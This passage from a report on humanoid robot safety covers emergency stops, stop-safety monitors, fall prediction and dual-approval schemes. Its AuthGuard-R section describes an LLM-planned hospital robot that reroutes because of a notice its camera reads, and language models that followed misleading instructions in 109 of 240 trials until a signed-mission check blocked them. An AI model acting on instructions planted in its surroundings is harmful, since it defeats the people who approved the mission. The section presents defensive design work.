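Engineers can prove that such a robot never crosses the edge, but the proof assumes that the sensors and the model of the robot are right. If the cameras miss the person, the filter has no value for x. The example also assumes that the robot changes speed instantly. At 1 metre per second, a robot that takes 0.3 seconds to respond can travel 0.3 metres too far, which is more than half of the margin.

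The condition can also be impossible to meet. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second from 1.5 m away, the robot would have to back away at 0.6 metres per second. If a conveyor is behind it, no permissible command is left. A humanoid can face the same problem even in a room with no obstacles, because the step that would keep it upright may be a step towards the person.

A filter based on control barrier functions can make stops less frequent, but it does not replace the safety channel. It often runs on the same computer as the learned controller and uses the same sensors. Unless engineers have developed it as safety-related software, it has no performance level.

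### How Agility's Digit got its stop

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid that moves plastic bins in warehouses and factories. By the third generation, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*, a remote emergency stop was the robot's only safety function. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. If the controller and the robot lost communication, Digit fell, a new risk nobody had accounted for. Agility does not explain why, but Digit most likely cut its own power when it lost the signal, which would have been the right response for a robot arm.

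Agility's engineers put a safety PLC, a dedicated industrial computer, on the Digit robot itself to intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. They also added a category 1 stop, so that Digit would come to a controlled stop before the power went off or when it lost communication, and a pendant that let on-site staff intervene. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) also lists an emergency stop button and a protocol for sending safety messages over EtherCAT, an industrial network.

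This put Agility ahead of much of its industry, if its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, was right. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes her telling a trade show audience that "we don't even have the basic" red button that stops a robot.

Agility says that the safety PLC provides functions that meet performance level d (PL d), which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. A performance level applies to a complete function, from the sensor to the motors. Cutting the power at PL d is routine, but bringing a walking robot to rest on its feet at PL d would be a breakthrough, and the company does not claim this in its announcements. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Something has to balance Digit during that time, and a safety PLC does not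 normally do this. A category 1 stop also ends with the power off, so Digit must by then be in a pose that it can hold without motor power, but Agility does not specify the pose.

The company itself did not consider these measures sufficient to protect people nearby, and kept every robot it deployed behind physical barriers.

### Digit 5

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed for cooperative safety, meaning that the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance without fences. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that it can also move out of a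 person's way. In Agility's promotional video, Digit 5 drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner.

Sitting down makes sense for such a heavy robot. Digit 5 is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to the Russian news report *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* (Фокин, 2026). A fall that lowers its centre of mass by 0.7 m would release about 890 joules, twice as much as for the 65 kg robot in the earlier example.

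However, the design also gives AI a new role, because learned software in Digit 5 detects the people for whom the robot has to stop. If that software misses someone, no stop command goes out, even if the safety controller is completely independent of the walking software.

Almost all public information about Digit 5's safety comes from Agility and its suppliers. The clearest outside check was of an earlier Digit, which passed a field evaluation at an online retailer's warehouse, according to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* (November 2025). In such an evaluation, a test lab recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, inspects the robot on site for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. Agility also called Digit "regulatory-approved", which is too strong. OSHA recognises the labs but does not approve robots, and Agility notes that these evaluations are site-specific.

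Before Digit 5 launched, the chip maker NVIDIA wrote that Agility was using NVIDIA's inspection lab to check the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity "before final third-party certification". The lab is accredited, but it belongs to a supplier of the robot's parts. Its certificate is a step towards certification by an outside body such as TÜV Rheinland.

Agility also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if the stop had never failed in that time, which the company does not claim, this would show with 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than about 46 times per million hours. Agility had reached those hours before it launched Digit 5, with its customers' robots working behind barriers.

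By November 2026, no customer had received the new robot. EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026) reports that Agility expects to supply the first ones in the first half of 2027. The company plans to deploy around 800 that year (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

### AI and safety logic on one computer

Digit 5 detects people with NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer module that combines AI processors with a "safety island". The island is a processor with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs, and NVIDIA describes it as physically isolated from the main processors. If the AI software freezes or overloads the main processors, the island keeps running and can trigger a stop. Manufacturers can also divide the main processors into two virtual machines, one with Linux for the AI and one with QNX, a real-time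 operating system, for safety-critical functions.

NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable". This means a manufacturer may use it in a safety function up to SIL 3, but the rest of the function must also reach that level. The two sides share a module, so overheating or a hard fall could disable both. NVIDIA's built-in voltage, clock and temperature monitors can catch some of these common-cause failures. A safety PLC in its own housing would be better protected, but it could not run a person detector.

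The detector needs the large processors on the main side. The island can check that the detector is running and that its hardware works, but not whether it has overlooked someone. (NVIDIA's camera-based system for permitting risky movements also makes its final decision on the island.)

### Wireless stops

A walking robot cannot trail a cable to a stop button on the wall, and someone who is afraid to go near the robot cannot easily use a button on its body. A wireless pendant solves both problems. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on one for Digit 5. FORT already sells a wireless stop with a range of 200 m and third-party certification to SIL 3, according to Automated Warehouse's *FORT Robotics releases Wireless E-Stop Pro for industrial environments*, but Digit 5 may use a different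 model.

A safety-rated pendant continuously sends the robot permission to run, and a watchdog on the robot stops it if that signal is lost. The robot therefore stops when the operator presses the button, the pendant's battery runs out, or the operator carries the pendant out of range. The certification covers the pendant and its link to the robot, but not how the robot responds when the signal stops.

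In a large fleet, people also need to know which pendant stops which robot. A single button for the whole fleet avoids this confusion, but it stops every robot at once. If each of 500 humanoids has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling during a stop, the chance that at least one falls is 39%.

Wireless links also give attackers a way in. A checksum doesn't protect against them, because they can calculate a valid one for a forged message. The pendant and the robot therefore need a secret key that proves where each message came from, and a protected counter so that the robot rejects recordings of old messages. A forged permission is the most dangerous attack, because it could keep the robot running after someone has pressed the button. Jamming the radio is easier, and no key prevents it. It only causes a stop, but that is still serious for a fleet of humanoids.

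An attacker may also target the robot's main computer. Agility's co-founder Shelton (2026) told US senators in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that allowed remote takeover. Agility competes with Chinese manufacturers. An intruder in the main computer can issue the worst possible commands, and the design rule already assumes this. The stop still works as long as the intruder cannot use that computer to change the safety controller's program or limits.

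### What the stop shares with normal work

A safety channel can decide on a stop and deliver the command without the learned controller. But to stay standing as it stops, a humanoid needs its leg motors, battery and tilt sensor, and often its walking policy, all of which it also uses during normal work. This dependence is the fail-passive gap again, and none of the layers above closes it.

A separate fallback controller does not depend on the walking policy, and if engineers develop it by a different method, it is less likely to make the same mistakes. But it still uses the same motors and sensors. Suppose that one in five losses of balance comes from a faulty motor or tilt sensor. Even a perfect fallback controller could then prevent only four in five falls. A second tilt sensor would be cheap and light, but a second set of leg motors is hardly practical.

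The fallback controller also has to start from whatever state the learned controller leaves the robot in. If the robot is already leaning too far or has a foot in the wrong place, no controller can stop it without a fall. The learned controller can therefore prevent a balanced stop without interfering with the safety channel. A Simplex switch would avoid this only if it acted early enough, which requires a good estimate of the states from which the fallback controller can recover.

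The arms are easier to stop than the legs. A safety channel could stop the arms and whatever they are holding, independently of the AI, by cutting the arms' torque and closing their brakes while the legs stay powered. The robot would then have to balance without moving its arms, possibly with a heavy box held out in front of it.

A designer can set a timer for cutting power to the legs. The fallback controller might get two seconds to bring the robot to its knees, after which the safety channel cuts the power regardless. If the robot is still on its feet, cutting the power makes it fall. Without a timer, a robot whose balancing software has failed could keep thrashing under power. Which risk is worse depends largely on whether the robot could still have stopped safely when the stop command came.

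## Can a robot predict a failed stop or fall more safely?

Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends partly on what it is doing when the command arrives. A robot standing with its arms at its sides only has to stay there, but one reaching over a conveyor may hit it while returning upright. Software that could tell such states apart would let an operator know when pressing the emergency stop is risky. Similar software can predict a fall shortly before the robot lands, giving the robot a moment to soften the impact.

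### Safely stoppable states

A state is safely stoppable if the fallback controller can bring the robot from there to its end pose, without a fall or collision, with at least a chosen probability. Sun and colleagues, in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the probability of a successful stop, in slightly simplified notation, as

V(x) = P(x_T ∈ E for some T ≤ T_max, and x_t ∈ S for all t from 0 to T | x_0 = x) is the probability that a robot starting in state x reaches the set E by time T_max and stays in the set S from the start through the moment it reaches E.

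Here x is the state in which the stop begins, given by the positions and speeds of the robot's body and joints. E is the set of end poses, and S is the set of states in which the robot is balanced, touches nothing it should not touch, and keeps its joints within their limits. V(x) is the probability that the robot reaches an end pose within the time limit T_max without leaving S on the way. The state x is safely stoppable if V(x) ≥ α, where α is the chosen minimum probability, for example 99%.

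V(x) depends on the fallback controller, so a better controller can make more states stoppable. V(x) also depends on the surroundings. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* mentions slippery floors, nearby people and objects in the robot's hands as reasons returning to a neutral pose could be risky.

### How PRISM works

Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a humanoid with 29 joints, and trying thousands of risky stops on a real one would probably wreck it. Sun and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, therefore estimated it with a method they call PRISM. Their G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and let go of it. A separate learned policy served as the fallback controller. It brought the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the floor and its arms in a default position. The method has six steps:

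1. Record the robot's states while it does the task. The researchers recorded 40 runs on the real G1, with a virtual work cell that they viewed through an augmented-reality headset, so that the robot could not damage real equipment. They generated further runs in simulation.
2. Put a simulated G1 into one of the recorded states.
3. Trigger the stop and let the fallback controller run.
4. Label the state "safe" if the robot reaches its end pose, and "unsafe" if it falls or hits something.
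5. Train a neural network, the monitor, to predict the label from the state.
6. Find the states where the monitor errs most, sample new runs more densely around such states, and train again.

According to the labels, a stop would have failed in 28% of the moments sampled evenly from simulated runs and 35% of the moments from real runs. Typically, the legs stayed in place and the robot did not fall, but its upper body hit something on the way to the end pose because the fallback controller moved the arms without any information about the surroundings. A controller that held the arms still, or knew where the conveyor was, might make many of these unsafe states safe, which would be better than predicting them.

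After 17 rounds of resampling, the monitor trained with PRISM recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states in simulation, compared with 78.3% for a monitor trained on a similar number of evenly sampled states. This comparison somewhat favours PRISM, because its 7,339 states came from 54 runs and were more varied than the 7,212 evenly sampled states, which came from only 30. Sampling all 54 runs evenly gave 89.2%, but required labels for 12,564 states. PRISM therefore saves simulation time but does not make the monitor more accurate than evenly sampling the same runs.

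Sun and colleagues then tested a monitor on five runs of the real G1 that were not used to train it. It recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. Sampling the same training runs evenly gave 93.3% and 77.3%, so here PRISM missed slightly fewer unsafe states but raised more false alarms. The states came from the real robot, but the labels again came from the simulator, because the researchers did not stop the physical robot in each state to see what would happen. The test therefore shows that the monitor's predictions largely match the simulator's labels for real states, but not whether those labels are right.

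A simulator can easily get the floor's friction wrong. When Sun and colleagues raised the friction beyond its usual range, the monitor's accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. They explain that the feet cannot slide a little during a hard stop on a floor with more grip, so the robot tips over their edges instead. Changing the joint damping and motor control settings made almost no difference to the monitor's accuracy.

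The share of unsafe states also rose, from 30.5% to 36.8%. If the monitor still caught the original unsafe states at the old rate, it caught only about 6% of the additional ones. These additional failures would be real falls, which matter more to a bystander than an arm bumping into a conveyor.

### Does 99% accuracy meet SIL 2?

The monitor scores each state, and a designer chooses the threshold for raising an alarm. Sun and colleagues tried several thresholds in simulation. A lower threshold was more cautious in this test, so the threshold apparently applies to the predicted risk of failure and not to V(x).

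| Threshold | Unsafe states caught | Safe states that raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 38% |
| 0.49 | 98.44% | 21% |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 12% |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 6% |
| 0.55 | 89.14% | 3% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 1% |

Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. They point to the most cautious setting, which misses 0.62% of unsafe states. Suppose that the robot gets into one unsafe state per hour. The monitor would then miss

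1 × 0.0062 = 0.0062 unsafe states per hour.

SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so this rate is about 6,200 times the limit. A robot that picks up and puts down objects all day would probably enter unsafe states much more often than once an hour.

The 99% probably comes from a separate scale in IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 62061, for functions that have to act no more than once a year. On that scale, SIL 2 allows a function to fail at most 1% of the times it is needed. For such rare events, the two scales roughly agree. If a robot entered one unsafe state a year and the function had a 0.62% chance of missing it, that would be about 0.7 failures per million hours. But a robot's stop function has to act far more often than once a year, so the hourly limit applies.

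The monitor checks the robot repeatedly, but the next check may not catch what the last one missed because the errors are not independent. Two states a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so the network will often make the same mistake on both. The benefit of repeated checks is unknown because the published accuracy is per state, not per dangerous episode.

SIL 2 also applies to the whole function, so the sensors, the computer and the fallback controller would have to meet it too. The hardware would have to detect or tolerate its own faults, and the software would have to be developed under the standard's rules. A high score on simulated stops in a single task doesn't show that a system meets any of these requirements.

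In the table, moving the threshold from 0.47 to 0.57 reclassifies 37% of the safe states, so those states all score between the two values. Yet Sun and colleagues describe the outcomes as quite deterministic, so if V(x) were the probability of a successful stop, it would be close to 0 or 1 for most states. The score is therefore useful for ranking states by risk, but a designer can't read it as that probability.

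### What to do with a warning

The monitor could trigger the stop by itself, as Sun and colleagues propose. Like the switch in a Simplex design, it would have to act while the robot can still stop safely. In this task, the risk peaks when the G1 picks up the object or puts it down, so stopping before every risky moment would keep the robot from ever picking up the object.

The monitor could instead delay a stop until the robot has withdrawn its arm from the conveyor. This might avoid some collisions, but it would let learned software delay the emergency stop.

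For now, the researchers use PRISM to alert a human operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely, according to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. For example, if the robot approaches a conveyor where somebody is working, the operator may want to stop it early or move it elsewhere. This use needs no safety rating as long as nobody relies on the absence of an alarm. Sun and colleagues also plan to study the unsafe states to improve the fallback controller. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) covers a related problem in humanoid acrobatics, where the robot may have to choose a controlled fall because it can neither finish a movement nor abort it.

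### Predicting a fall

A robot can also lose its balance when no one has pressed a button, but most such accidents seem to give some warning. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from papers, demonstration reports and online videos. About 73% included two or more warning signs within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, such as a slight slip of the foot and a sudden jerk of the torso.

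*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) describes a fall predictor for an earlier, 48 kg version of Digit. A small neural network uses the last quarter of a second of the robot's movement to estimate whether and when it will fall. In 200 simulated tests with pushes to the back, it predicted falls 1.17 seconds ahead on average and raised no false alarms. When the prediction triggered a switch to Agility's own controller, the robot stayed up in 97% of the cases that would otherwise have ended in a fall.

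The predictor did worse when the pushes differed from those in its training. For pushes from the side, the false-alarm rate rose to 13%. After the team retrained it with 400 simulated pushes from the side, the average false-alarm rate for pushes from all directions fell to between 0 and 0.3%, and it still gave about 1.2 seconds of warning. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a standing robot. The team ran just 13 tests on the physical Digit, and because they switched to the recovery controller whenever the software predicted a fall, nobody knows which of those predictions were false.

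Walking leaves a robot less time to react. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a fall predictor for the G1 on simulated runs in which the robot slipped, tripped, was pushed, or had noisy sensors and delayed commands. They labelled the first two-thirds of each fall as safe and the moments just before impact as falling, and left the ambiguous part in between out of the training data. Their chosen version gives 0.41 seconds of warning and mistakes 0.06% of stable states for falls. Another version, trained with a longer stretch labelled as falling, gives 0.70 seconds of warning but mistakes 0.16% of stable states for falls.

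Even a false alarm rate of 0.06% may be too high. The predictor runs 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, so if the errors were evenly spread, it would raise about 108 false alarms an hour. The rate should be far lower in ordinary walking, because the simulated robots were under heavy disturbance, and Meng and colleagues saw no false alarms in their push tests on the real G1. But a false alarm makes an upright robot throw itself to the floor, which is worse than a needless stop, and a short series of pushes cannot show that false alarms are rare enough.

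The 0.41-second warning is also too short for people to move out of the way. Someone who reacted instantly and walked away at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.66 metres, which is not enough to clear a full-size robot, so any protection has to come from the robot.

### Learning to fall

Once the predictor classifies a fall as unavoidable, SafeFall switches control to a second learned policy, designed to land the robot with as little damage as possible. Meng and colleagues trained this policy by trial and error in simulation, with penalties for hard impacts and overloaded joints. It usually pulls in the legs so that the lower body lands first, and uses the arms and elbows to cushion the fall.

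In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons with SafeFall and 4,036 newtons when the ordinary walking policy kept running until impact. The researchers advertise this 68.3% reduction. A fairer baseline is a robot that damps its joints, which many robots can already do. The average peak force with damping was 3,138 newtons, so SafeFall reduced it by 59%.

On the real G1, the measured impulse, which is force added up over the duration of the impact, was 22.1% lower than with damped joints. This is close to the 18% reduction in the simulation, but it does not confirm the much larger reduction in peak force. The policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

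Other groups have added abilities that SafeFall lacks. Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Crash Course*, let the user choose the robot's final pose. They tested ten poses by pushing over a 16.2 kg Disney robot with a stick, which caused no noticeable damage. Their system has no fall predictor. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* describes a single policy that tries to prevent falls, softens those that happen, and gets the robot up again. Its training started from five recordings of people falling and standing up. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds a depth camera so that the robot can adapt its landing and recovery to the terrain.

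### Protecting people instead of the robot

Falling onto a person was the most common of Wen's twelve accident types, with 18 of the 126 events. (Half of the events came from online videos, so this share is not an accident rate.) Yet most learned falling policies aim to protect the robot.

Meng and colleagues penalised an impact on the head or hands 1,000 times as heavily as one on the shins or shoulders, and an impact on the torso or elbows only half as heavily. This makes sense if the head contains expensive cameras and the torso has a strong shell. But a hard elbow may be the worst part to land on a person. The falling robot also stretches out its arms and sometimes turns its waist by 180 degrees, which could injure someone who would otherwise have been out of reach. A lower peak force may still benefit a person, but the researchers measured the force of impacts with the floor.

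Strauch and colleagues' method could in principle be extended to protect people. They showed that a policy will protect whichever part of the robot the designer marks as sensitive. When they gave extra weight to a battery pack on the robot's back, the force exceeded in only 5% of falls dropped from 3,322 to 811 newtons. A designer could likewise place simulated people next to the robot and penalise contact with them, but the real robot would also have to detect where people are.

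In *Direction-Changing Fall Control of Humanoid Robots*, Goswami, Yun and colleagues aim to protect bystanders by changing the direction in which a robot falls, using calculated movements instead of a learned policy. When someone is near, they prioritize limiting damage to others over limiting damage to the robot. A toppling robot rotates about one edge of its support polygon. Lifting a leg or taking a step changes that edge, which changes the direction of the fall. Moving the arms and body can shift the direction further.

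The researchers tested this on a NAO, a 57 cm, 5.2 kg robot. They divided the area in front of it into four sectors, put dolls in three of them, and pushed the robot from behind. It fell into the empty sector in all four trials, which used different arrangements. In another test, lifting the right leg turned a forward fall into a fall to the right, at about 90 degrees, although the controller had predicted 114 degrees. On a robot 1.7 m tall, an error of 24 degrees would shift where the head lands by about 0.7 m, enough to hit somebody standing beside the intended gap. The NAO's motors also stalled under load in some tests, and a full-size humanoid puts much more load on its motors.

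Padding works without prediction or power. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* describes a layer that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. On the 42 kg PM01 robot, it lowered the peak pressure on the floor in a fall from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. When the robot's arm struck a sandbag, it lowered the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. These tests measured the robot's effect on something other than itself, though a sandbag cannot show how badly a person would be hurt. The padded robot also survived more than thirty falls without visible damage, which would make staff less reluctant to press the emergency stop.

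A learned fall requires power until the robot has landed, which conflicts with Brooks's argument that a falling robot should go limp so that its legs cannot kick anyone. In tests, controlled falls damage the robot less, but nobody has shown whether a controlled or limp fall is safer for bystanders. According to Goswami and colleagues, a full-size humanoid takes 0.8 to 0.9 seconds to fall after a mild push, so a timer like the one for a balanced stop could cut the power after about one second. This would also keep the robot from getting up by itself when someone might be lying next to it.

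## How can a risky action be made to need two approvals?

Dual authorisation requires two independent sources to approve a risky action before the robot takes it. This is needed because stopping a robot does not undo what it has already done, such as cutting into the wrong thing or carrying medicine to the wrong patient.

Any one source may stop the robot, but a risky action needs approval from every source. A source that breaks, loses its connection or never responds counts as a refusal. This rule works well when doing nothing is safe, such as when a robot is waiting outside a door. It works less well when the robot is holding a patient, because it can't wait indefinitely.

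The two permissions should also reach the motors or the tool by separate routes, like the two contactors in a stop circuit. If one program combines them, a single error in that program can allow the action without both approvals.

### Two hands of one operator

The two-hand control on a paper-cutting guillotine requires the operator to press a button with each hand. This prevents a cut while one of those hands is under the knife, but both inputs come from the same person, so it provides no second opinion about whether to cut. *New Standards Defining the Basics of Manual Workstations*, a white paper from the machine-guard maker Axelent, quotes the definition in ISO 13851, under which the operator needs both hands to start the dangerous movement and to maintain it. Letting go of either button therefore stops the knife.

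Operators sometimes wedge one button down to free a hand. The ISO standard has three types of two-hand control, and *Two Hand Controls* (2020), a checklist from the International Social Security Association (ISSA), lists what each must do. A Type II control does not start again until the operator has released both buttons, so a wedged button works for one stroke at most. A Type III control also requires the operator to press both buttons within half a second of each other, so a wedged button does not work at all. The standard has separate clauses to prevent operators from pressing the buttons with a hand and the elbow of the same arm, or with one hand and another part of the body.

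ISO notes that a two-hand control protects only the person using it. Anyone else needs their own panel or a guard, and Axelent adds that the operator must have a full view of the danger zone. Even the operator is less protected with a humanoid than with a guillotine, because a guillotine's knife stays a known distance from the hands on the buttons, while a humanoid can walk up to the panel.

### Enabling switches

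Technicians sometimes have to stand inside a robot's fence while it moves, for example to teach it a new position. They hold an enabling switch, which usually has three positions. The robot can move only while the switch is squeezed to the middle position, and it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder. *Operation of enabling switches*, which quotes the US robot standard R15.06, explains that people in an emergency may drop what they are holding or grip it more tightly. A simple dead man's switch, which stops the machine only on release, would keep the robot moving if the technician gripped it more tightly. According to *IDEC HE1G Three-position Grip Switches*, a product page from the distributor Mouser, the switch does not turn on as it passes back through the middle position when the hand relaxes after a hard squeeze, so the robot does not start again.

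Holding the switch only permits movement. Under the IEC (2020) standard for these devices, a separate control must start it. The two approvals are therefore a person's grip and a motion command. On a conventional arm, both usually come from the same technician, while on an AI-driven robot the command could come from the learned controller. Requiring both stops a movement that starts when nobody is ready for it, or one that surprises the person holding the switch.

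An enabling switch can stop an unexpected movement in time only if the robot is slow. DGUV's *Industrial robots* allows a robot to move at up to 250 mm per second with the guards open, if the technician has an enabling switch and a control that must be kept pressed. If the technician takes half a second to react, the arm travels 12.5 cm before it even begins to stop. A humanoid's hand swinging at 2 metres per second would travel a metre. On a walking robot, letting go of the switch must also trigger a controlled stop, because cutting the power could make the robot fall on the person holding the switch.

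A pressed switch does not prove that someone is paying attention. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a fatal heart attack. His slumped body kept the dead man's pedal down, so the train did not stop. Many railways now also require drivers to respond to a buzzer at intervals.

Enabling switches can be combined so that a robot moves only while several people each hold one. If three technicians are in the robot's cell, all three must hold their switches. According to B-COMMAND's *Enabling switch in the HRC*, a supplier's guide, everybody in the danger zone must carry an enabling switch. An annex to the robot standard that ISO (2011) published also covers the use of more than one enabling device. Holding a switch confirms only that a person is ready, not that the movement is a good idea. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a newer standard for industrial robots, also covers "single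 point of control", which means that only one place at a time can start a movement, even if several people must permit it.

### Select, then execute

Power companies often use a two-step command to open or close a circuit breaker remotely. The operator's workstation first sends a "select" message naming the breaker. The substation equipment reserves that breaker and reports the selection back. If the selection is correct, the operator confirms it, and the workstation sends an "execute" message. The equipment acts only if this message matches the selection and arrives before a timer runs out.

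Here the two sources are two messages, usually sent by the same operator from the same workstation. The method catches a garbled message or a click on the wrong breaker, but it does not catch an operator who has misunderstood which breaker to open, or an intruder at the workstation, who can send both messages.

*OT Actuation Finality* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, argues that DNP3 and IEC 61850, two protocols that support such commands, can establish that a command is authentic, but an authentic command can still be wrong. It adds that a plant's safety system does not stop most harmful commands, because they never push the plant past the limits at which that system reacts.

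For robots, two steps are most useful when software has to interpret an instruction. If someone asked for "the box by the door", the planning software would reply that the robot is about to lift box 17 and carry it to bay 4, and the person would confirm or correct this. The confirmation must apply only to box 17 and bay 4. Otherwise the software could choose another box afterwards and still have permission.

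### Two people

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons guards against an individual who is mistaken or malicious. In a US Minuteman launch centre, two officers compare the code in a launch order with a sealed code from a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. They then turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre must do the same, so a launch takes four keys.

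The US Air Force also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. But the officers check whether the president's order is authentic, not whether it is wise. An authentic order given by mistake would pass their checks, and nobody else has to agree to it.

None of the humanoid makers' announcements, research papers and safety rules discussed so far requires two people to approve a robot's action. Other manufacturers may require this, possibly without publishing it. Among the rules, those on enabling switches for several technicians come closest, and a research proposal called AuthGuard-R goes further.

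### A person and an automatic check

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a design for robots whose actions are planned by a large language model. A person first approves a mission, which specifies the robot, the objects it may handle, the areas it may enter, and a time limit. The approval is digitally signed so that any change to it can be detected. The language model then proposes actions one at a time. One program checks whether each action is within the signed mission, another checks whether it is physically safe, and the robot carries out the action only if it passes both checks.

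In the main example, a hospital robot has to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103, so the language model changes the plan. The safety check accepts the new route because it is safe, but the mission check rejects it because nobody has signed a mission to Station 103. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission.

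The mission check stops a harmless movement that nobody asked for, and the safety check stops an approved movement that would hit someone. Many errors are therefore covered by only one check. If the operator signs for the wrong station, the mission check holds the robot to that station, and the safety check won't stop the robot if the movement is safe. The checks can also share an input. If the robot's positioning system places it in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, both may approve an action in the wrong room.

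Chepuri and Srivastava tested the mission check by giving two language models misleading instructions. The models followed these instructions in 109 of 240 trials, and the check rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is expected, because the check compares each action with a signed list. The trials used plans, not a moving robot, so they do not show how often the description of an action matches what the robot physically does.

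The design also adjusts the number of approvals to the risk. Driving down a public corridor may need only the operator's approval, while entering a restricted area may also need a supervisor's. Switching off a safety interlock or handling hazardous material may need approval from a set number of people in a larger group, such as three out of five. Fixed rules assign the risk level, so the language model cannot lower it by describing an action differently. However, the "operator" may be a hospital's scheduling program, so a hospital that wants two human approvals has to specify that both approvers must be people.

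### Outside cameras and a forklift

Autonomous forklifts often stop unnecessarily when loading trailers because, in the narrow space, their sensors mistake walls and cargo for obstacles. NVIDIA has published an example system that uses warehouse cameras to prevent these stops. When the cameras show that the area is empty, a program mutes the forklift's own safety system so that the forklift can work at full speed. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

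According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the program mutes the onboard system only if all of the following are true:

- The forklift is inside the trailer.
- The number of people inside the trailer is zero.
- Nobody is in the restricted area near the trailer's entrance.

Otherwise the onboard system stays on. The cameras count people crossing a virtual line at the entrance, adding one for each person who enters and subtracting one for each who leaves. Missing someone who leaves keeps the count too high, which only slows the forklift. But if the cameras miss someone entering, the count stays at zero and the forklift may drive towards that person with its safeguards muted.

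The system turns the safeguards back on when the camera images may be unreliable. A separate program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and scenes that differ from the training images, for example because a light has failed or steam is in the way. The system also discards old data. After a fault, it keeps the safeguards on until every fault has cleared and it receives a release request. The release resets the program's internal state. If this sets the count to zero, someone should check that the trailer is empty before the release.

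Making muting depend on the cameras adds an approval, because the forklift cannot relax its safeguards by itself. But while the forklift's onboard check for people is muted, only the cameras protect anyone who walks in. If the onboard sensors and the cameras each miss 1% of people, the muted forklift still misses 1%.

NVIDIA says the result is more reliable than onboard sensors alone. This is plausible, since ceiling cameras can see over cargo, but the company gives no detection rates. A designer who wanted two checks throughout could keep part of the onboard system active, such as a bumper that stops the forklift on contact.

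The guide also gives an example in which Agility's Digit works normally when people are more than 2 m away, slows down when they are between 1 m and 2 m away, and makes an emergency stop when they are closer than 1 m. Developers can change these distances and should do so, because someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the last metre in about 0.6 seconds, while the G1 in the Siemens cell needed up to a second to stop.

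In this example, the program that receives the commands collects them for a tenth of a second and follows the most cautious one, so a single "stop" overrides any number of "normal" commands. The guide's sample code for an earlier stage gets this wrong by keeping only the command for the last event in a batch. If the first event is a person half a metre away and the last is a person at a safe distance, the code sends "normal". The program also does not treat a missing command as a refusal. If none arrives within the tenth of a second, the robot continues with the last decision until a separate watchdog reacts.

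### How much a second check adds

Suppose that two checks each wrongly permit 1% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, both permit the same bad action in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of cases,

which is a hundred times better than one check. But some errors have a common cause. A person behind a cabinet, for example, is hidden from both the robot's camera and a supervisor who watches its video. If 10% of each check's errors are of this kind, the two checks together permit

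0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%.

This is about nine times better than one check. The two checks share nearly all the remaining errors, so a third check vulnerable to the same causes would lower the figure only to 0.10%. If half of the errors were shared, the second check would only about halve the number of bad actions that get through.

The second check also refuses more good actions. If each check wrongly refuses 5% of them, independently of the other, the two together refuse

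1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

The table applies these figures to a million proposed actions, of which 1,000 are bad.

| | Bad actions permitted | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 49,950 |
| Two checks, independent errors | 0.1 | 97,403 |
| Two checks, 10% of wrong permissions shared | 1.1 | 97,403 |

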